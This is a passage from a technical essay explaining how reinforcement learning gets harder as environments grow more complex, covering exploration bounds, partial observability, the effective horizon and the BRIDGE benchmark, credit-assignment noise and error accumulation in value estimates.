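# How the difficulty of reinforcement learning grows with the complexity of the environment

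## Reinforcement learning and what makes an environment complex

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right answers. It acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things are going. Biedenkapp (2026) points out in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* that the method's best-known successes came where accurate simulators existed, such as Atari games, StarCraft II and car racing. These agents typically fail in settings even slightly different from the ones they trained in.

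A common explanation is that reinforcement learning gets harder as the environment gets more complex, and that the real world is more complex than a simulator. The environment is everything the agent acts on: its states, the effects of actions, what the agent observes and the reward it receives. The explanation is probably right in some sense, but "harder" and "complex" can each mean several things, and these do not always increase together.

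A delivery robot can use reinforcement learning to find the door at the far end of a corridor of twenty floor tiles. At each step it observes its tile number and moves left or right. When it reaches the door, it gets a reward of 1 and goes back to the start to try again. It gets no reward for any other step. After enough attempts it learns to go right. In an office building the same robot has to deal with lifts, locked rooms and people. In a city there are also traffic, weather and streets it has never seen. The loop of observation, action and reward is the same in all three settings.

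### States, returns and contexts

The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, written π, which in current work is usually a neural network.

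The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, often with a discount: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return,

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗrₜ ],

where the average runs over starting states, the policy's own choices and the chance events of the environment. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a feel for the numbers. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84, so the faster route wins, though not by much.

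The discount also limits how far ahead the agent looks, because γ = 1 − 1/T amounts to expecting about T more steps. At ten decisions a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to about 20 steps, or two seconds. That might be enough for avoiding a kerb, but the reward for reaching a customer five minutes away would be discounted to almost nothing. The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent has to connect actions with their consequences.

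An MDP assumes that the robot sees its state. But if the robot has only a camera and sees a grey door in a building with forty grey doors, it cannot tell from that image alone which door it is facing. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this case by giving the agent observations that depend on a hidden state. The right action may then depend on everything the robot has seen so far. In principle, the robot can keep a probability for every possible location and update these by Bayes' rule, but computing the best policy that way is intractable in general. Engineers usually feed the network the last few observations, which discards older ones, or use a recurrent network that carries a memory forward.

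A contextual MDP is a family of MDPs that differ in a context, such as the map, the weight of the parcel or the friction of the floor. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) uses a version in which the environment draws a context at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. The context may be visible or hidden, and it can set the starting states, the effects of actions and the reward (*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

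A hidden context can make even a tiny problem unlearnable. In Biedenkapp's example, an agent chooses between two actions and receives a reward of 1 if its action differs from a binary context and 0 if it matches. If both contexts are equally common and the agent cannot see which one holds, no amount of training raises its expected reward above 0.5.

### How the agent learns

Value-based methods estimate how much return to expect from each state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this by adjusting each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

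V(s) ← V(s) + η[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ],

where η is a small step size. In the corridor, the tile beside the door gets a sensible value first, then the one before it, and so on backwards. Q-learning applies the same idea to pairs of state and action, after which the agent can simply take the action with the highest estimate.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent runs some episodes, and the algorithm shifts the network's parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. For many common kinds of policy, this provably converges to a local optimum, whereas Q-learning can diverge once a neural network replaces the table of values. However, the same action can precede very different returns, and this noise can make learning slow. Actor-critic methods train a value estimate alongside the policy to reduce the noise.

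### Seven ways for an environment to grow

"Complexity" is an umbrella for at least seven properties. On the robot, each can rise with the others staying roughly where they were.

| Property | Change to the corridor | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| States | Forty side rooms open off it, none of which the robot needs to enter | The route and the reward |
| Actions | The robot gains twelve speeds and a horn | The floor; left and right still suffice |
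| Horizon | The robot decides ten times a second instead of once | The places and the distances |
| Hidden information | A camera replaces the tile number, and the tiles look alike | The effect of every move |
| Randomness | The wheels slip on one step in ten | The layout and what the robot sees |
| Variety between instances | Parcel weight and floor grip change every morning | Any single day is as simple as before |
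| Other agents | A second robot starts using the corridor | The building and the reward |

The seven kinds of complexity overlap somewhat. Adding a second robot also adds states, because that robot has its own position, and variety that the first robot cannot see is also hidden information. In the city all seven increase together, so an engineer can learn little about the cause of a failure there.

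That is why researchers experiment in artificial environments. Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *MDP Playground*, built environments with as few as eight states and eight actions, in which they could increase one source of difficulty at a time, such as reward delay, the share of rewarded sequences, noise or irrelevant features. Adding irrelevant dimensions to a movement task lowered performance even though the relevant part stayed at two dimensions. When each state was shown as an image, learning became harder with each type of transformation added (shifting, scaling, flipping or rotating). The effect of horizon was less simple, because performance was best at an intermediate time-step length. Tuning that length in established simulated-robot tasks improved performance by up to 100% in some cases.

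Rajan and colleagues left out settings with several agents. For these settings, *Graph-Based Complexity Metrics for Multi-Agent Curriculum Learning* (2025) proposes a score that rises with the unpredictability of the dependencies between agents, with crowding, and with the number of agents competing for too few goals. The score correlates strongly with measured difficulty (0.952), but its weights came from validation against difficulty rankings, so the correlation is only a weak independent test of the score.

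### Four meanings of "harder"

An environment may be called difficult because training in it takes too long. This is usually measured by sample complexity, the number of interactions the agent needs to reach a stated level of performance. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) contrasts this with regret, the reward the agent loses while learning by acting worse than the best policy would have. A robot that drops a thousand parcels while learning and then works perfectly could have low sample complexity but very high regret.

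Or she may mean that the robot copes with the floors it trained on but fails on the others, which is a problem of generalisation. The standard test is to train an agent on one set of contexts and then test it, with no further learning, on a separate set from the same distribution. The drop in performance is called the generalisation gap.

Robustness concerns bad cases, such as a wet floor unlike any in training or a person who blocks the robot on purpose. One can train for robustness by maximising return under the worst conditions an adversary can set. Biedenkapp notes that the resulting policy is very conservative and does less well under average conditions.

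Finally, the robot may deliver every parcel on time but hit people's ankles on the way. If the reward counts only parcels, its return is still perfect. Safety concerns the harm an agent does, whether or not the reward accounts for it, so a learning curve can look excellent while safety gets worse.

The claim that complexity makes reinforcement learning harder can now be stated so that evidence could refute it. A test keeps the algorithm, network and training budget fixed, and raises one named property of the environment while holding the others as constant as possible. The claim must specify whether the agent will need more interactions, show a larger generalisation gap, lose more performance under changed or hostile conditions, or cause more harm. If the specified measure stays flat or improves, the claim is false for that pairing of property and measure. Seven properties and four measures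 make twenty-eight pairings, and there is no particular reason to expect the same result for all of them. A theorem about the worst environment of a given size does not settle these cases, since the environments people actually use may be much easier.

The test also needs a measure of complexity that does not depend on the agent's own failures. Otherwise "complex" just means "agents do badly here", and the claim is true by definition. This is a practical problem for language-model agents, which are pretrained language models that act through tools over many steps. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026), which studies models that work at a computer's command line, objects to using a model's pass rate as the difficulty of a task, because the rate also reflects that model's particular weaknesses. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes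 designers who grade tasks by structure, such as the number of rounds of tool calls or the expected length of the best plan, and others who calibrate difficulty against strong models or the median human player.

### Why no single number measures complexity

Theorists have several formulas for scoring the difficulty of a tabular problem, one with few enough states and actions to list, as a single number. Conserva and Rauber divide the difficulty these formulas capture into that of reaching all the states and that of working out a good policy from the data gathered there.

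The diameter measures how hard it is to reach states. It is the expected number of steps from one state to another under the best policy for getting there, for the pair of states where this number is largest. In the twenty-tile corridor, the diameter is 19. The environmental value norm measures how much the value of the next state can vary after a single action, which is part of what makes estimation difficult.

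In small grid worlds, Conserva and Rauber raised the probability that the environment would replace the agent's action with a random one. The diameter rose sharply because the agent took longer to reach any chosen state. The value norm fell because the agent's choices mattered less and neighbouring states became more similar in value. A well-tuned agent's regret grew, but more slowly than one would expect from the diameter. The same change therefore made the environment harder in one respect and easier in another, and a single score would need some way to weigh the two against each other. The one existing measure they discuss that combines both applies only to finite horizons, and there is no efficient way to compute it.

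Difficulty is easier to predict in a narrower class of environments. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, considered only deterministic environments with a single rewarded goal. They used one number to measure the difficulty of finding the goal by random play, and another, the number of actions times the average length of the shortest solution, to measure the difficulty of learning from experience. Across four puzzles and grid worlds, each with 32 different sets of actions, a combination of the two numbers predicted the sample complexity of four algorithms well. However, the method can only compare variants with the same set of states, and it requires listing those states, which limits it to environments with no more than about ten million.

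Outside the tabular case, one approach is to run thousands of untrained networks with random weights and measure how strongly the weights determine the return. The more they do, the easier the task should be. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested this on simulated robot arms that reach for a target. With a reward that rises as the arm gets closer, the measure rated a two-jointed arm easier than a one-jointed arm of the same total length, at 4.20 against 4.15, but trained agents learned the one-jointed task more easily. With a reward only at the target, a related measure also rated the two-jointed task easier, although a standard algorithm could not solve it without an added technique. The tests covered only small tasks and one learning algorithm, but a measure that fails on them is hard to trust on an environment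 as complex as a city. One likely reason for the failure is that random networks never explore or improve, so the measure captures little of what happens during learning.

The most direct evidence concerns the form in which the agent observes the state, which tabular measures leave out. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) gave agents the same MDP either as an image or as a list of numbers fully describing the state. They used two kinds of grid world with under a hundred states, and versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout with millions of states. The main agent was DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning.

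Images generally gave worse results than numbers in the small worlds, sometimes drastically so. On a four-by-four frozen lake without added randomness, DQN scored 0.98 from the numbers and 0.00 from the image. In Freeway and Breakout, however, it did better from images. The states, actions and rewards were the same in both conditions. Conserva and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that networks are better suited to smooth inputs than to the long, table-like lists that these games require.

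They then tried to predict DQN's regret from the diameter, the gaps in value between the best action and the others, and the effective horizon (roughly, how many steps ahead the agent must search exhaustively, with random play after that, to identify the best next action). A single linear model that also included the type of game and the form of observation explained 9% of the variation. Separate models for each form of observation explained about 60% for the lists of numbers and 30% for images. Models for a single type of environment explained between 42% and 96%, and different predictors mattered in each. On the frozen lake the tabular measures were significant and the form of observation was not, while the reverse was true in Freeway.

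Four types of environment is a small sample, and Conserva and colleagues defend the generality of their findings by repeating the runs with PPO, a policy-gradient method, whose performance correlated at 0.81 with DQN's. However, their tables of returns show that the two algorithms sometimes differed in how they responded to images. In the ten Freeway variants without added randomness, DQN did better from images every time, while PPO did worse from images in nine, though with wide scatter between runs. The effect of randomness also varied between environments. When the environment replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, PPO's return from images on the two eight-by-eight grids rose from below 0.1 to above 0.8, presumably because the random moves helped it explore. The same change lowered PPO's returns from images in nine of the ten Freeway variants. A difficulty score computed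 from the MDP alone could not have distinguished these cases, because part of the difficulty depends on how well the environment, the form in which the agent sees it and the learning algorithm suit each other.

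## Exploration: finding reward in a large environment

An agent cannot learn from a reward it has never received, so it first has to find one. In the twenty-tile corridor, a robot can do this by moving left or right at random. If it stays where it is when it hits the near wall, it reaches the door after 380 steps on average. There are over half a million possible sequences of 19 moves, but the robot doesn't need any particular one, because a wrong move only sets it back one tile.

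A combination lock is harder to explore. Suppose the robot has to enter a sequence of ten presses, choosing one of four buttons each time. It gets a reward of 1 if all ten presses are right and nothing otherwise, and then the lock resets. Only one of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences earns the reward, so a robot that presses at random needs about a million attempts on average, or about ten million presses.

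### The worst case

No algorithm can do much better than this on every lock. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove it in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* for deterministic MDPs, where an action taken in a given state always has the same effect. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of steps it needs to have at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. With A actions and a horizon of T, one algorithm has a sample complexity of at most T⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ on every deterministic MDP (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up), and every algorithm has a sample complexity of at least T(⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ − 1) on some deterministic MDP.

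The first half of the proof uses a brute-force algorithm that tries a random half of the Aᵀ action sequences and keeps the best. Because the environment is deterministic, an optimal policy is an optimal sequence of actions, and there is at least a 50% chance that the algorithm tried one.

For the second half, imagine Aᵀ locks that are identical except for which sequence gives the reward. Every wrong attempt returns a reward of zero, so it rules out one lock but doesn't help tell the others apart. After n attempts, an algorithm can identify the rewarded sequence for at most n + 1 of the locks, the n whose sequences it has tried and one more that it guesses from the rest. To have an even chance on every lock, it needs n + 1 to be at least half of Aᵀ.

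For the ten-press lock, the bound is about 5.2 million presses. With twenty presses, there are 1.1 trillion sequences and the bound is 11 trillion presses. In a simulator that runs a million steps a second, the ten-press search would take about five seconds and the twenty-press search about 127 days.

### Searching with a plan

In the proof, every sequence of presses leads to a different state, so the ten-press lock has about 1.4 million states, and none of them shows whether the robot's presses so far are correct. If the lock also has a display that counts the correct presses and reads "jammed" after the first mistake, it has only twelve states (zero to ten correct presses, and jammed), but still a million sequences and a single reward.

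A robot that presses at random gains nothing from the display. A directed explorer remembers which actions it has tried in each state and seeks out untried ones. It tries the buttons one by one until the display shows 1, then repeats that press and tries the buttons from there, which takes at most four attempts per position. One such algorithm, R-MAX, treats every untried action as if it gave the maximum reward. Laidlaw and colleagues show that in a deterministic MDP it needs at most states × actions × horizon steps, which for this lock is 12 × 4 × 10 = 480. For the twenty-press version, the bound is 22 × 4 × 20 = 1,760, compared with 11 trillion.

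However, most reinforcement learning systems do not explore like this. As *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out, they mostly rely on short-sighted methods that work poorly on long tasks, such as adding noise to the action or taking a random action a fixed fraction of the time. So the exponential growth in difficulty is partly a result of how people build these agents.

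Another remedy is to change the actions by adding skills, which are ready-made sequences that the agent can use as a single action. If the combination is 2-3 repeated five times, a fifth button that presses 2 and then 3 raises the chance of opening the lock by pressing buttons at random from one in 1,048,576 to about one in 1,256. But if the pair 2-3 appears nowhere in the combination, the same button lowers the chance to one in 9,765,625, because each useful button now comes up one time in five instead of one in four. Li and colleagues prove more generally that skills help less when the solutions are hard to compress, and that adding fixed sequences can make exploration harder. They also find that skills help exploration more than they help the agent learn from experience it already has.

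### Hidden states

If the display is switched off, the lock still has twelve states, but the robot sees nothing until the last press. The bound of 480 no longer applies, because directed exploration requires knowing the current state. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares this kind of lock to a row of slot machines, one for each sequence of presses, where the robot can learn about a machine only by playing it. This is why, in the worst case, the number of samples needed to learn a POMDP grows exponentially with the length of the episode, even when there are few states. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) calls the known exponential bounds for finite POMDPs essentially unimprovable.

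Their own result shows why the growth is exponential. They allow any kind of environment, as long as the true one is on a known list of N candidates, and give an algorithm that acts nearly optimally on all but about N log²N steps. No algorithm can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. The number of exceptions is therefore roughly proportional to N, and each extra press on the lock multiplies N by four.

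These results concern observations that carry no information, but most sensors carry some. The robot that cannot tell its grey doors apart may pass a staircase a few steps later that shows which door it was at. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) defines a class of "weakly revealing" POMDPs, in which the observations over the next few steps give at least some statistical evidence about the present hidden state. It proves that a polynomial number of samples is enough for this class, even when there are more hidden states than possible observations. The paper's algorithm keeps every model that fits the data about as well as the best one, and acts on the most optimistic of these.

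The guarantee weakens as the signals become harder to tell apart. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) derives its bounds from locks whose signals are as similar as the definition permits. The guarantee also covers only the number of samples needed. Liu and colleagues note that their algorithm is still computationally inefficient, because finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete even when the model is fully known. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

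### When the states are images

Counting states also fails when the agent's observations are too detailed. If the robot watches the display through a camera, each of the twelve states can produce a huge number of pictures. Even at ten by ten pixels in black and white, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, or about 10³⁰. If every picture counts as a state, the bound for the directed explorer is about 5 × 10³¹ steps, far more than for brute force.

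*PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) presents an algorithm that learns near-optimal behaviour. The number of episodes it needs does not depend on the number of possible observations, and grows only logarithmically with the number of policies under consideration. The algorithm assumes that a small number of hidden states underlies the observations, and that the agent has a class of functions that can predict long-term reward from the current observation.

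Weaker assumptions may not be enough. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs locks with rich observations that an agent given only a class of policies cannot learn efficiently, even if it can begin episodes from a helpful spread of states. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) describes such a lock in which the observations reveal essentially nothing about the key, so the agent has to learn from rewards alone. Guessing the key from the starting state takes a number of samples exponential in the square root of the horizon, and restarting from other states does not avoid this.

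These results depend on how far experience in one state constrains the agent's beliefs about others. One measure of this is the eluder dimension. For a class of possible value functions, it is the length of the longest list of state-action pairs in which the values at earlier pairs never determine the value at the next. This is roughly the number of times the agent can encounter a value it could not have predicted. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (2013) shows that for a plain table, where no entry constrains any other, the eluder dimension equals states × actions × horizon, which is 480 for the lock with the display. If the possible value functions form a polytope with d dimensions, the eluder dimension is d. In each episode, the paper's algorithm either earns the optimal reward or reduces the dimension by one.

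Mou, Wen and Chen (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with Policy Space Generalization*, extend the idea to classes of policies. In one of their examples, a policy looks at D binary features and chooses between two actions according to whether the number of features switched on in some fixed subset is even or odd. With D = 20 there are 1,048,576 such policies, as many as there are sequences on the ten-press lock, but the eluder dimension of the class is 20. The measure is less useful for many of the policies that people actually train. Mou and colleagues note that it can be infinite even for simple linear threshold rules.

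### Why random exploration often works

The worst case gives a poor account of practice. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps. DQN and PPO both explore more or less at random, and both solve it in under 1.5 million. To find out why, Laidlaw and colleagues analysed a very simple algorithm called GORP, for Greedy Over Random Policy, which fixes one action at a time:

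1. It lists every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence it runs m episodes, playing those k actions and then acting at random until the end.
3. It averages the returns for each sequence, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average.
4. It replays the actions it has kept so far and starts again from the state they lead to, until it has chosen all T actions.

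GORP runs T rounds. Each round tries Aᵏ action sequences, with m episodes of T steps per sequence, so the total is T²Aᵏm steps, or T²Aᴴ where H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. It combines the depth of the exhaustive search with the number of random trials needed to tell a good action from a bad one.

The original lock has one reward, at the end. After the correct first press, random play gets the other nine presses right once in 4⁹ = 262,144 tries. With k = 1, GORP therefore needs m to be of that order, and H is about 10, the full length of the lock.

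Now suppose the lock gives a reward of 1 for every correct press until the first mistake. The right first button always earns at least 1 and the wrong ones earn 0, so a single trial of each is enough. Then k = 1, m = 1 and H = 1, and GORP opens the lock in 10² × 4 = 400 presses, although the states, actions and horizon are the same as before. H stays at 1 even if the lock adds up these rewards and gives the total at the end, because GORP compares whole returns. A temporal-difference learner would still have to carry the value back across ten presses.

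More reward does not always help. Laidlaw and colleagues also consider a lock that gives a reward of 1 for the full combination and an immediate reward of 0.75 for a wrong first action. Random play makes the wrong action look better until the search covers the entire sequence.

For the 50 steps of Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The resulting bound is about 180 million steps, which is over a hundred times more than PPO and DQN needed, but much closer to what they needed than 10²⁵.

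### The BRIDGE dataset

To test the idea more widely, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic MDPs from common benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels from Procgen (a set of generated video games) and 33 on the small grid worlds of MiniGrid. The MDPs have 3 to 18 actions, horizons of 10 to 200 steps, and from tens to tens of millions of states. The researchers shortened some horizons to keep the number of states manageable, and listed every state so they could compute the bounds exactly. They then trained PPO and DQN for five million steps on each MDP.

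"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" first checked whether an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest expected return if it acts randomly afterwards. This is the algorithm GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy) with k = 1 and unlimited trials.

| Is it optimal to be greedy on the values of random play? | PPO finds an optimal policy | PPO does not |
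|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

The property holds in 104 of the 155 environments, which is surprising given how badly random play usually does. PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments that have it and 29% of those that don't. The 24 failures in the top row may be environments where the property holds but is hard to detect. In the lock with a single reward, for example, the right button is very slightly better under random play, but it takes hundreds of thousands of trials to notice. The effective horizon accounts for the number of trials needed, unlike the yes-or-no property.

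*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) suggests that the pattern may arise because deep reinforcement learning roughly approximates a policy that chooses actions based on which ones a random player tended to take in episodes that went well. Its evidence on the effective horizon comes from small deterministic environments.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared the effective horizon with earlier bounds. One of these, the covering length, is the number of random episodes it takes to try every action in every state. Another, the planning window, is how many steps of future rewards the agent has to consider. The error in the table is the typical factor by which the predicted sample complexity differs from the measured one.

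| Predictor | Rank correlation with PPO's sample complexity | Typical error | Correct on whether PPO succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| States × actions × horizon | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| DQN's measured sample complexity | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

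PPO succeeded in 95 environments, so always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time. The worst-case bound is barely more accurate than that. Multiplying states, actions and horizon gives an estimate of about the right size, slightly closer than the effective horizon's, but it is little help in deciding which of two environments is harder. The effective horizon ranks environments by difficulty about as well as another algorithm's actual results do.

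For DQN, the effective horizon again ranks environments better than the planning window does, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.58, but the two predict success almost equally well, at 86% and 85%. Researchers probably keep benchmarks on which algorithms make some progress, so other environments may resemble the lock more often than the benchmark environments do.

### Environments with randomness

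In a deterministic environment an agent can succeed by memorising a single sequence of actions. If the environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one, no fixed sequence works reliably, and GORP cannot keep returning to the same state to compare actions. BRIDGE left open whether the effective horizon still matters under these conditions.

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this question with an algorithm called SQIRL. SQIRL trains a neural network to predict the return of random play from any state and action, rather than averaging over episodes from one state. It then refits the network k − 1 times to the reward plus the predicted value of the best next action, rather than listing all sequences of k actions. The number of samples it needs is exponential only in a stochastic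 version of the effective horizon, provided that the network predicts well on the kind of data it was trained on.

Each step in the 155 environments had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, which made the environments random. In more than half of them, always choosing the action with the highest expected return, assuming random play afterwards, still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. GORP solved only 26 environments, SQIRL 69, DQN 76 and PPO 96. SQIRL's sample complexity had a correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN. SQIRL never solved an environment in which both PPO and DQN failed.

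This is good evidence that the explanation does not depend on memorised sequences. But Laidlaw and colleagues searched for the best k and the smallest workable m in each environment, and SQIRL's figures don't include that search. Repeated actions are also a fairly mild form of randomness, though they seem to have affected the algorithms differently. DQN had solved 117 of the deterministic versions and PPO 95, but the two studies' settings differ somewhat, so this comparison is rough.

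The effective horizon also does not capture what an agent gains by applying what it learned in one state to similar ones. Nor does it depend on whether the agent sees an image or a list of numbers, which made a large difference in the experiments of Conserva, Sasso and Rauber.

### Changing the reward

Reward shaping adds rewards for progress in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewarding each correct press on the lock cuts the effective horizon from about 10 to 1. A bound based only on states, actions and horizon cannot reflect this, because shaping changes none of them. The effective horizon also changes when the starting policy is better than random play, such as one pretrained on human data.

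Laidlaw and colleagues tested reward shaping on 77 modified versions of the MiniGrid environments. The changes in sample complexity predicted by the effective horizon correlated with the actual changes at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window did worse for PPO, at 0.20, but better for DQN, at 0.70. The effective horizon's predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, whereas predicting no change would have been off by 1.3 and 1.9. Their conclusion that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping therefore seems too generous. It gave some indication of which shaped rewards would help more, but apparently exaggerated how much they would help.

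Raw size is therefore most informative about environments like the lock, where only one sequence earns reward and the agent sees no sign of progress. Four more presses multiply the search there by 256, whatever the algorithm. In other environments, it may be more useful to run GORP and see how long it takes. Computing the effective horizon exactly requires a full list of the states, but running GORP does not, and GORP's measured sample complexity on BRIDGE correlated with PPO's at 0.79.

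## Long horizons: assigning credit and accumulating errors

After finding a reward, an agent has to work out which of its actions led to it, and then repeat them without making mistakes. At ten decisions a second, a five-minute delivery involves 3,000 actions. Perhaps only one of them, a turn at the second junction, determined whether the delivery arrived on time.

### Noise in assigning credit

Policy-gradient methods are noisy partly because they credit an action with every reward that follows it. Suppose a robot turns left and then collects a reward at each of the next hundred steps. If the turn affected only one of those rewards, the other ninety-nine still count toward its credit and add noise.

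In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) measured the effect of this noise in an environment where they could change the horizon without changing anything else. At every step the agent sees a random image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and names the digit. It immediately gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its answer does not affect which digit comes next.

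Each action therefore affects only one reward. The researchers artificially lengthened the horizon by having the algorithm credit each action with later rewards too, multiplied by γ for each step of delay, where γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1). With h = 1, γ is 0 and only the immediate reward counts. With h = 256, γ is 0.992, and the reward for one digit is mixed with the rewards for a few hundred later ones.

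Those later rewards have nothing to do with the action, so they contribute only variance. If each has variance v, the variance of their discounted sum is

v(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) = vγ²/(1 − γ²) = (v/4)(h + 1/h − 2).

The result that Hilton and colleagues give for the whole policy gradient has the same form. Its covariance matrix, which describes how much the gradient varies from one sample to the next, is approximately

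Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2).

Σ is the noise that would remain if the algorithm credited each action with only the right reward. Π is the noise from crediting actions with unrelated rewards. Neither depends on h. The bracket is 0 when h = 1, 8.1 when h = 10 and 254 when h = 256, so at long horizons the second term grows in proportion to h.

An algorithm can offset a doubling of the variance by using twice as many samples for each update, so the number of interactions it needs should be a constant plus a multiple of h. How much the horizon matters depends on the relative size of the two kinds of noise, Π and Σ. Going from h = 1 to h = 256 multiplies the variance by 255 if Π is as large as Σ, but by only about 3.5 if Π is a hundredth of Σ.

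To test the prediction, the researchers counted the interactions that networks of different sizes needed to reach 99% accuracy, with h between 1 and 256. The counts lay close to a straight line, though the fit was worse for short horizons and for larger networks. At the shortest horizons, increasing h reduced the number of interactions needed, which the researchers suspect was due to poorly chosen training settings.

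The formula assumes that the environment draws each state from the same distribution, whatever the agent did before, and that episodes never end. Most environments don't meet these assumptions. In the MNIST task, rewards are never really delayed and the agent never has to explore. So the experiment is good evidence about the drawbacks of looking further ahead, but it can't show how hard learning is when the agent needs to look ahead. In the corridor, for example, an algorithm with h = 1 would have very little noise but would learn nothing except on the last tile.

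A longer horizon adds few interactions compared with exploration. Doubling the horizon at most roughly doubles the number of interactions, while going from ten to twenty presses on the combination lock multiplied the worst-case bound by about two million. Hilton and colleagues speculate that in ordinary environments, the horizon that matters is the delay between rewards and the actions the agent is currently learning. This delay may grow during training, as the agent moves from skills with quick feedback to skills with slower feedback.

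### Small errors in a chain of estimates

Temporal-difference learning avoids much of this noise because it uses only the next reward and the estimate for the next state. However, the update passes any error in that estimate on to the estimate for the current state.

Suppose the robot is four moves from the door and every move has a reward of −1, with no discount. The true value of each tile is then minus the number of moves left. A neural network rarely fits its targets exactly, so suppose each estimate comes out 0.1 too high.

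| Moves from the door | True value | Target (−1 plus the next estimate) | Network's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −2 | −1.9 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −3 | −2.8 | −2.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −4 | −3.7 | −3.6 | 0.4 |

Every estimate is within 0.1 of its target, so the training loss looks small, but the estimate four moves away is off by 0.4. At 4,000 moves, it would be off by 400. If the small errors were random in sign, they would partly cancel, and the typical total would be 0.1 × √4,000, or about 6.3. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error at any point on such a chain is exactly the sum of the small errors from there to the end.

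One remedy is the n-step return, which adds up n actual rewards and then adds an estimate of the rest. With n = 2, the target two moves from the door is −2, and the network's estimate is −1.9. The target four moves away is −2 − 1.9 = −3.9, and the estimate is −3.8. The error there is 0.2 instead of 0.4, because two estimates contribute to it instead of four.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in another kind of combination lock. The lock has a row of 256 to 4,096 states and two buttons. In each state, one button moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every press earns a reward of −1 until the lock opens. The agent learns offline from recorded presses that cover every state and both buttons evenly, so it doesn't have to explore.

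They trained DQN with one-step targets and with 64-step targets. In the longest lock, value has to pass through about 4,096 estimates with one-step targets and 64 with 64-step targets. One-step DQN's success rate fell faster as the lock grew. The two versions fitted their targets about equally well, but one-step DQN's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end. A larger network, a lower learning rate or slower updates to the targets helped little or not at all.

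This matches the chain worked out by hand. But the recordings for 64-step DQN were unusually convenient, because each one contained only correct presses or only wrong ones. A correct recording therefore gives exactly the return that the best policy would get over those 64 steps. Real recordings usually contain both good and bad actions.

### Robots with a billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues also tested whether more data would solve the problem. They used four difficult simulated robot tasks: moving eight cubes to given positions, solving the puzzle Lights Out with a robot arm on a 20-button and a 24-button board, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. For each task they generated up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount. They tried to remove every other difficulty by giving the agents numerical states instead of images and leaving out goals unlike those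 in the data.

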